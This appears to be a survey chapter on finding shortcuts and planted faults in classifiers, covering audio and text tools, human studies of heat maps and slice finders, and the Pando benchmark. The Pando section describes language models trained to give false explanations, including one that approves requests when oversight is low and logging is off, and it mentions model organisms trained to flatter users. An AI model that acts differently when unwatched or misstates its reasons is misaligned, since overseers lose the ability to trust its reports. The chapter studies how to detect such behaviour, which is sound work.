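Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a tool that describes the shortcut in words. For each of five target sounds (applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids), they trained one classifier with a planted correlation and one clean classifier. In the first classifier's training set, every clip of the target sound also contained a particular background sound, such as laughter during applause, while in the second's, no clip of the target sound did.

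Their tool works as follows:

1. It cuts a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes.
2. It trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the output from which segments are silent. This gives each segment an importance score.
3. It silences everything except roughly the most important tenth of the clip.
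4. Six audio-language models, which can describe recordings in words, each write a caption for what remains.
5. For each of the six, a language model reads the captions of 30 clips per class and extracts five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others.
6. The tool keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models led to it, and a person reviews the final list.

The researchers tested each classifier on clips with and without the background sound to check which correlations the classifiers had learned as shortcuts. The table shows average recall, the mean of a classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

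| Target and planted cue | Recall with cue | Recall without cue | Matching concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The drop was statistically significant for every pair except dog and clock, so the researchers counted four learned shortcuts. The tool named three of them clearly. For wind it produced only "Continuous Sound", which counts as a miss under the paper's own score, although a user who listened to the clips might work out what it meant.

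The evidence that the bird classifier relied on wind is also weaker than it looks in the table. The clean classifier, whose training clips had no wind, scored 0.762 on clips without wind and 0.845 on clips with it. The windy clips were apparently easier for some other reason, which could account for nearly half of the drop.

Only one of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, led to "Wind", so the tool discarded the right answer. That model was also the only one that led to the expected concept for every classifier. A user couldn't have known this in advance, and the tool uses voting because any one model may invent sounds.

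Casper and colleagues had a similar problem with vague descriptions when they used ChatGPT to summarise captions of SNAFUE's pictures. ChatGPT identified cats and children correctly, but for other sets of pictures it named the objects and left out some qualities that seemed to matter, such as colour.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring could hardly have detected one. For a clean classifier, they count the tool as successful if its list includes the target sound, whatever else is on the list. The clean applause classifier's list of "Beep", "Applause", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion" therefore counted as a success, even though "Beep" had more support than "Applause". They explain that many of the clips had crowd or music tags and that music sounds like a beep when the tool cuts it short. They suggest that such concepts may reveal unplanned shortcuts, but they didn't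 test whether the classifier relied on crowds or music. Their results do support the narrower claim that no clean classifier's list included the cue planted in its counterpart.

The captions may mention laughter only because every applause clip in the planted set contained it. Captions of randomly chosen segments might have mentioned it too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The dog classifier is some evidence against this explanation, since all its dog clips contained a clock and the tool never named one. That is a single case, though, and the audio-language models may be worse at recognizing clocks than laughter.

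According to the abstract, the approach "reliably uncovers learned shortcuts". But three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true recovery rate, assuming the cases are independent. Even TextCAVs' perfect score on the secret triggers is compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. These intervals account only for the small number of cases, and the rate could easily be lower for a different kind of cue.

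### Checking a named cue in text

A phrase like "Crowd Noise" is most useful if the user can test whether the model relies on it. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava built for text classifiers, includes such a test. GPT-4o reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text matches the pattern. For the task of judging how two sentences relate, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the tool removed duplicates and faulty code. The tool then selected ten that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another.

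The next step looks at examples where the cue and the label disagree. Suppose the cue is a negation in the second sentence, which usually goes with "contradiction". UNMASK takes the pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and compares how often the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" there with how often it gives that answer when there is no negation. It uses a two-proportion test:

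$$z=\frac{r_1-r_0}{\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> are the two rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of pairs, and *r̄* is the rate for all pairs combined. If the classifier answers "contradiction" for 30 of 200 pairs with the cue and 80 of 1,000 without it, the rates are 15% and 8%, and *z* is about 3.1, which passes UNMASK's threshold of *p* < 0.01. But pairs with negations may differ in other ways that make them look like contradictions, so passing doesn't prove that the negation is responsible. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so this step removed none of them.

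In the stricter causal check, GPT-4o rewrites an example without the cue, code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model judges the label without seeing the original one. UNMASK accepts a cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites kept the right label.

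Three of the nine cues that this check confirmed for BERT are different measures of how many words the two sentences share, so the nine aren't all separate shortcuts. When an example contains several cues, GPT-4o also tries to remove them together, so the effect measured for each cue may include the effects of the others.

The only cue that neither classifier seemed to use was "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", but BERT may well use it. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about the same as removing ordinary negation (7.9 points), which passed the test. Only 27 rewritten pairs were available, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

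Ravuru and Srivastava didn't plant any cues, so UNMASK has no recovery rate on planted shortcuts. They compared its results with biases that earlier researchers had documented, and it found the well-known ones: shared words, negation and sentence length. This is weaker evidence than finding a secret trigger, because GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of these biases. The prompt also gives it strong hints, since the examples of things to check include "set intersection for word overlap" and length ratios.

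Toxic comment classification was a better test. The classifiers treated mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity. Without using the dataset's group labels, UNMASK produced cues that covered six of the eight labelled groups, all except "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words by their association with the toxicity label found only insults.

For film reviews, UNMASK selected cues such as "excellent" and "stupid", but the causal check rejected all 13 that it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to judge. However, GPT-4o had to preserve each review's sentiment while removing the word, so it may have replaced "excellent" with other praise. The classifier's answer would then stay the same even if it depended heavily on words of praise.

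In the toxic comments, the causal check accepted words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them had a larger effect than removing any other cue. Insults are relevant to toxicity, just as praise is relevant to a positive review. The check can show that a classifier relies on insults, but not whether they are a shortcut.

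## What people conclude from explanations and slices

A program can check whether a bright patch on a heat map covers a planted tag, but in an audit a person has to notice the patch and decide whether it is a reason to reject the model. In studies of this task, people often miss planted faults that the tool's output could have revealed. Sometimes they do just as well without the tool, using only the model's predictions.

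### Would they recommend the model?

Alongside the automated tests in their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge networks that identify dog breeds. Some networks were sound and others relied on a planted cue. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. The researchers showed participants the networks' predictions, either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV concept scores, or a ranking of training images. They warned one of two groups about possible cues. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

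| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been warned rated the faulty network 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 without one. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rated it as low as 2, and Adebayo and colleagues count only that group as having rejected the network.

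A neutral rating of 3 could still be a partial warning. It is a point lower than the rating from people who saw only predictions, and this difference was statistically significant for all three explanations. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, it is also a point lower than the rating for the sound network. If a company investigated every network that its reviewers felt neutral about, these explanations might have helped it stop the faulty one.

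But the same company would also have investigated the sound network if its reviewers had used the ranking of training images, because people who used that ranking gave both networks a 3. A one-point gap may also not mean much in this experiment, because people who had been warned but saw only predictions, without explanations, rated the faulty network a point *higher* than the sound one.

People who saw TCAV scores rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, whether or not they were warned. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the networks apart.

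A rating measures discovery only indirectly. Someone can give a 3 without noticing the cue, or notice the cue and still recommend the network. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, decided against this kind of question because people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Ratings may therefore understate what people noticed. But a vague unease is not much use to an auditor because it doesn't suggest what to test next, so I would count the 3 as a failure to discover the shortcut, even if it is a weak sign that something is wrong.

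In an earlier experiment, people were more willing to reject a faulty network. For their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photos, predictions and heat maps for four dog breeds at a time, and rated each network on the same five-point scale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. For each kind of heat map, most people who judged the network that relied on the background said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the network.

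A map that highlights the background looks wrong to anyone who knows the network is supposed to recognise dogs, so these testers didn't need to suspect a particular cue. The maps in the 2022 paper may have been less informative, since SmoothGrad maps of tagged dog photos matched the ideal map about equally well for the normal and faulty networks.

The testers were most confident about a network trained on mislabelled images, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three kinds of map. But they overwhelmingly based this judgement on the network's wrong predictions rather than the heat maps. Judging by predictions works for a fault that causes visible mistakes, but not for a shortcut whose cue agrees with the label.

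### Naming the features a network uses

Sixt and colleagues asked people more directly whether a given feature mattered to the network. They generated pictures of two animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of one pair of legs. In a narrow range of leg positions, the two animals are equally likely. Within that range, they made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network can gain accuracy by using colour. Block shape varies with leg position only outside this range, so it adds no information. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the label.

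The researchers changed one feature at a time to check which ones the network used. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of the network's answers, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for the background. The figures for shape and background are close, but changes in shape tended to push the network's score in a consistent direction, while changes in the background did not. The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant.

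They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who had copied their answers or seriously misunderstood the task. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. It used only the network's outputs.
- The concept display highlighted the image regions that went with recurring patterns in the network's activations.
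- The counterfactual display showed how a picture would have to change to alter the network's answer.

The counterfactuals relied on an unusual property of this network. It converts a picture *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*) in a way that it can reverse exactly, then calculates its score as *f*(*x*) = *w*<sup>T</sup>φ(*x*) + *b*. The researchers could therefore shift the numbers in the direction *w* and convert them back into a picture:

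$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big),\qquad f(\tilde x)=f(x)+\alpha\,w^{\mathsf T}w$$

As α grows, the picture changes in whatever way raises the score. If the network uses colour, the animal should gradually turn redder or bluer.

Participants marked each of the five features as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

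| Display | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline grid | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They raised the share of people who found the colour shortcut from 59% to 82%, but also raised the share who wrongly blamed the background from 4% to 21%. An auditor who cares more about avoiding misses than false alarms might still prefer counterfactuals.

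People using the concept display did worse than guessing on every feature. Since background and posture were irrelevant, we can infer from the figures that 81% of people called the background relevant, while only 46% called the legs relevant, though the network used them most. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, which it could not do for colour and shape because they occupy the same blocks. One participant complained that the highlighted animal could be due to "color, shape or rotation".

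The false alarms from counterfactuals came partly from the display itself. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the changes in each picture, and it detected a slight shift in the background, about a tenth as large as the shift in colour. Of 21 people who said they noticed this shift, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine thought the change was too small to matter.

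Other mistakes came from expecting every picture to fit a rule. Some people saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies and decided that colour was irrelevant. Most of them missed the colour shortcut. People who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with exceptions. This matters for real shortcuts because a cue may affect a network's output in some cases but not in others.

The baseline did well, but a grid sorted by the network's score reveals features that correlate with the score, whether or not the network uses them. In a grid of hand X-rays from the bone-age training data, the tagged images would cluster at the pre-puberty end even if the network predicted age from the bones alone. In this experiment, the network used every feature that correlated with the label. The results therefore don't show how often people would blame a correlated feature that a network ignores. The text classifiers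 in UNMASK's tests sometimes ignored such features.

Participants also chose from a list of five features, which made the task easier than identifying an unknown cue without a list. The answer options in the survey about trojan images made that task easier in the same way.

### Wolves and huskies again

Heat maps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which returned to the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the background. The researchers trained the same type of network as in the original experiment on a similar set of photos. They asked people to predict the network's answers rather than say whether they trusted it, on the theory that someone who understands a network's rule can apply it to new images.

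The 242 participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five photos with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photos. Most saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting, because a map might have given away the answer. The network was wrong on half of the photos, so someone who always named the animal correctly would score 50%.

The researchers measured a heat map's usefulness by comparing people who had studied with it to people who had studied without one:

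$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after }K\text{ examples with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after }K\text{ examples without maps})}$$

In the final round, people without maps predicted 62.9% of the answers and people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1%, a utility of 1.34 (the second figure divided by the first). The table shows each method's overall utility across the three rounds. It also covers two other tasks, in which a network told apart two families of leaves or two species of fox. As a control, another group saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking in the photo, made without using the network.

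| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For wolves and huskies, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map. The control map didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing a colourful image. This is good evidence that people can learn a shortcut from heat maps.

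It is also close to the best case for an auditor. The snow and grass are large, easy to name and separate from the animal. Because the model had misclassified half of the photos, participants saw many animals on the "wrong" background. An auditor whose test data resembles the training data would see few such photos, or none.

The best method differed between wolves and leaves. Plain gradients were among the weakest methods for the wolves' background shortcut but did as well as any method on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient maps suit fine details such as veins, while Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit large areas such as snow. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't use this to choose a method.

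No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to heat maps showing which part of an image influences the network, but not which feature of that part matters. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The same problem would arise with a shortcut that subtly changes the object itself, such as a colour cast from one hospital's scanner.

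More faithful maps were not more useful. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the most highlighted pixels and recording how far the network's score fell. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the best on this measure. An automated score may therefore be a poor guide to which tool will help a person.

### Explanations that contain the answer

When people learn little from a heat map, either the map is wrong or they have misread it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to separate these possibilities with an "oracle", an artificial heat map designed to point to the right answer. If people still fail with the oracle, the quality of the map can't be the reason.

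The planted fault was mislabelled training data, not a shortcut. The researchers trained one network to detect buses and trains, and another on data in which the images labelled as buses and trains showed cars, vans or trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then chose which network was more likely to be right about new images. The oracle's map highlighted a vehicle, if there was one, when the network detected a bus or train, and some other object when it didn't. If both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter map. The difference between the two maps always indicated the correct choice.

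In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. The oracle's hints were useful in this task but didn't determine every answer. The table gives average accuracy for both tasks. Some participants saw maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the questions.

| Heat maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
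|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant. People who had the oracle throughout still chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time. Their maps were correct and contained the answer, so the errors came from how people read them.

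The lack of a significant gain is weaker evidence, because Im and colleagues split only 43 people into seven groups of about six. For choosing a network, the results are compatible with the oracle raising accuracy by 20 percentage points or lowering it slightly. The oracle also wasn't quite a good explanation in the ordinary sense, because participants had to work out what it meant from examples, and they interpreted it in widely different ways. A heat map with one bright spot on a hospital tag would be easier to read.

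In their written descriptions, 41.7% of participants with the oracle mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Yet people with the oracle did not choose significantly better, perhaps because they saw this fault as one quirk among many and didn't realise how much it mattered.

Maps also seem to have distracted people from simple patterns. In the blur task, blurring never turned a "no bus or train" answer into a "yes". Of the people without maps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 33.3% of those with the oracle. People who had maps throughout tended to interpret each map on its own, while those who had them only for the examples more often compared new images with similar ones they had seen. An auditor looking for a shortcut needs to compare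 images, because a cue is suspicious only if it recurs across them.

### Describing a failure slice

A slice finder does some of this comparison by grouping similar mistakes, but the user still has to say what the images in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step with Domino and PlaneSpot in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They planted no shortcuts and used the mistakes that an ordinary network made when detecting objects in COCO photos. They had no list of the network's faults, so they could not calculate a recovery rate, but they could check whether people's descriptions were true.

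Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices. Each slice appeared as a grid of 20 photos, with red borders around the network's mistakes. For each slice, the student described a group of photos on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". A third of the slices were random collections of mistakes, which served as the baseline. Three students described each of the 60 slices, giving 180 hypotheses.

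Johnson and colleagues could check only the 136 of these hypotheses for which they found at least 15 matching photos. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the described group was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the object class as a whole. 35% of the hypotheses from random mistakes were correct, compared with 49% of those from PlaneSpot and 73% of those from Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

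Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were still wrong. Its lead over PlaneSpot is surprising because PlaneSpot recovered more of the blindspots that Plumb and colleagues planted in networks trained on COCO. The gap between the two tools in the human study could be due to chance, but it suggests that the tool that recovers more of a planted group doesn't necessarily produce the slices people describe best.

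The students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. These figures may overstate the agreement, because Johnson and colleagues treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of their two annotators did. A benchmark that gives a tool full credit for returning the right images doesn't test whether people agree on what those images show.

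The students also marked which of the 20 photos in a slice matched their description. The number of matches was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 photos matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

The earlier example of zebras with people helps explain this result. A slice that contains only the misclassified 10% of these photos is coherent, but it makes the network's accuracy on them look like 0% when it is actually 90%. If the network is also right about 90% of all zebra photos, people in the picture make no difference to its accuracy.

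Examining the slice more closely won't correct this error, because the photos that contradict the hypothesis are not in it. Johnson and colleagues suspect the tools are prone to this because they search for groups with high error rates. Several students said they wanted to see more photos than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was".

Johnson and colleagues therefore tested each hypothesis on other photos. For a group Φ within a class *D*, they calculated

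$$\text{gap}(\Phi)=\text{accuracy}(D)-\text{accuracy}(\Phi)$$

For the zebras, the gap would be 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the hypothesis would fail. If the network were right about only 60% of zebras with people, the gap would be 0.3, so the hypothesis would pass.

Finding the examples is harder than doing the subtraction. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photos of each class by how well they matched the description, then checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highly, and the network does unusually well on these. It detected broccoli in 88% of the photos that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in 58% of all broccoli photos. To allow for this, they compared each group with typical photos of the same class. When they repeated the calculation in two other ways, the share of correct hypotheses changed considerably.

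| How they measured the gap | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photos against typical photos of the class | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Matching photos against the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Photos that fit the description better than the class name, against the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino came first and random mistakes came last in every version, so the ranking is fairly reliable. The 73% figure is unreliable because equally reasonable checks give 53% or 89%.

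*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, which uses language models to find relevant text when a user already has a hypothesis, such as that a toxicity classifier misjudges comments about Muslims. The user enters "Muslim", GPT-4 can help write instructions and label a few examples, and a smaller model then labels every comment in the dataset as inside or outside the group. This finds comments that a keyword search would miss, such as one about Saudi Arabia that never uses the word "Muslim".

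Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members they already knew. Its F1 score, which is 100% only if a tool finds every member and nothing else, averaged 63.0% with a simple question and no examples, and 75.9% with examples and some human editing of the instructions. Selecting a group from 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators. The labelling models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably be more accurate.

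Classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups, though imperfect, revealed all seven. They also produced one false alarm, for hate speech about gay people. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group, slightly above its average, but 63.8% on SemSlicer's version.

A check like this requires suitable examples. Someone who suspected that the bone-age network fails on pre-puberty hands without a tag would have to make such X-rays by erasing the tags from existing images.

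## Language models with planted rules and behaviours

Suitable examples are much easier to make for a language model than for an X-ray network, because an auditor can write any input and read the answer. The auditor can also ask the model why it gave that answer. In planted tests, these two steps reveal a good deal, and most tools that read a model's internals have added little. But few of these tests planted a shortcut in the strict sense.

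Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted shortcuts in language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. A model organism is a language model that researchers train to have a known unwanted behaviour so that they can test tools on it. One shortcut leads to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another to aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to low doses for Asian patients. To check that a model relies on a cue such as the patient's sex, the researchers compare how often it picks the biased answer on two sets of questions that differ only in whether the cue appears.

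Other model organisms have a habit that needs no particular cue, such as flattering every user, so an auditor can notice it in almost any conversation. To find the arthritis shortcut, the auditor has to compare patients and notice that the patient's sex changes the diagnosis. An auditor's success rate on planted habits is therefore a poor guide to how often the same auditor would find a shortcut.

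### Hidden rules over ten fields

Pando, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, comes closer to a shortcut test because each of its models bases its answers on a few known features of the input. The models answer one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Each input has ten fields, five binary and five numeric. Each model follows a hidden decision tree, whose depth is the number of fields it uses, from one to four.

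The researchers trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples each. They kept only the copies that followed their planted rule on more than 95% of new inputs. Of the 720 models, a third also learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on entirely different fields, and a third learned no explanations.

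The table shows the paper's example of a depth-three rule, for a model that judges policy violations and has learned to give false explanations for its judgments.

| Field | Value in this input | True rule | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight level | Low | Low | |
| Logging | Off | Off | |
| Risk estimate | 90 | Above 70 | |
| User authorisation | Unauthorised | | Unauthorised |
| Request complexity | 85 | | Above 80 |
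| User trust score | 22 | | Below 50 |
| Deployment phase | Deployment | | |
| Tool access | Enabled | | |
| Conversation turns | 12 | | |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | | |

The model follows a decision tree in which every path checks the oversight level, the logging status and the risk estimate. The tree has eight endings, each with a yes or no answer. For example, the model answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. When asked for its reason, the model lists the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request and the trust score, none of which affects its answer.

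Auditing these rules is much the same job as auditing the arthritis model, because the auditor has to work out which features of the input determine the answer. The rules aren't strictly shortcuts, though, since no field is more relevant to the task than any other.

For each model, an automated auditor is given ten random inputs with the model's answers and must predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples and any tool output, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the remaining inputs. Always predicting the more common answer among the ten examples scores about 48%.

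Auditors often recover part of a rule. One car-buying model used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but an auditor with white-box scores missed horsepower. It concluded that the model outputs "yes" exactly when the car is white and has front-wheel drive, and 75% of the auditor's predictions were right.

### When asking the model would have been enough

A white-box tool can help auditors predict a model's answers better than they could from examples alone, even when the tool reveals only a rule that the model would have stated truthfully if asked. The better predictions then aren't evidence that the tool found hidden information. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

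On the models with truthful explanations, auditors with only examples were right 73.0% of the time, and the best white-box tool raised this to 79.4%. Auditors who instead had the model complete a sentence beginning "yes, because" or "no, because" were right 81.8% of the time. Without this last comparison, the white-box tool's 6.4-point gain would look like a strong argument for reading a model's internals.

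Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

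*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already reveal. The gain can't be negative because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The gain has an upper limit because the best predictor always chooses the more probable answer, so the tool can improve accuracy only by changing that probability. Pinsker's inequality limits the average change by the amount of information the tool adds. The gain is zero if the tool adds no information, and at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points, if it adds 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

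However, the proposition applies only to ideal predictors. A real auditor can also benefit from a tool that adds no information but makes the examples easier to interpret. Pando's results don't rule out this benefit, because its auditors without the tool didn't make the best possible use of the examples.

### What the white-box tools added

The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for models of all depths. The last column gives an F1 score for how well the auditor identified the fields in the rule, for models without explanations.

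| What the auditor received besides examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation | Fields identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
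| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Gradients and relevance patching, a variant of gradients that uses different rules to trace the answer back through the network, consistently improved on examples alone. The other white-box tools did not, and neither did several other ways of selecting features from the sparse autoencoders. The gain from gradients is small compared with the 90% confidence intervals, which extend about two points either side of each average. But the auditors saw the same examples from the same models, and gradients helped with all three kinds of model, so the gain is probably real.

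False explanations did some damage. Auditors who relied on them scored 73.1%, about two points worse than auditors who had only the examples.

Some of the white-box gain may reflect the limits of GPT-5.1 as an auditor. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. Without access to the models' internals, it scored 77.1% on models with no explanation and 78.5% on models with false explanations, about the same as an auditor with gradients. The program had an advantage because it was designed for decision trees, the form the rule took. It still scored lower than relevance patching at identifying the fields (68.0% against 78.4%), so relevance patching seems to provide real information about which fields matter.

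The depth of the rule affected accuracy far more than the choice of tool. With examples alone, auditors scored 94.4% on rules that used one field and 57.2% on rules that used four. Relevance patching helped most at depth two, where it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. At depth four, accuracy with patching was only 60.8%. A tree of that depth has 16 endings, and ten examples can't cover them all. If every ending were equally likely, even someone who knew every split in the tree would have seen an example of the right ending for only about 48% of new inputs, and by guessing the rest would be right about 74% of the time.

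For finding shortcuts, knowing which fields a model uses matters more than knowing its exact rule. An auditor who learns that a medical model uses the patient's sex can investigate further without knowing every threshold. At depth four, auditors with relevance patching named 46% of the fields in the rule, compared with 28% for auditors with examples alone. Of the fields they named, 81% were in the rule, compared with 50% for auditors with examples alone.

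Besides their list of fields, the auditors had another advantage over someone looking for a hospital tag in that the inputs combined the fields' values at random. If a model approved every used car, the examples would probably include used and new cars in all colours and at all prices, so condition would stand out. But in the bone-age training data, the tag and the age group always go together, so examples alone can't show which one the network uses.

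Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code, an AI coding agent, about 25 hours and $600 of computing to improve the auditor. It tried 78 versions, using sparse autoencoders, attention weights and other signals as well as gradients. On car-buying models, the final version scored 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, but it found no new source of information in the models.

### Reading the question or reading the decision

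To find out why most tools failed, the researchers used each tool's output on 80 car-buying models to score the five fields with two possible values. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it. A useful tool's scores should depend mainly on whether the rule used the field.

| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
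|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoders, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoders, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

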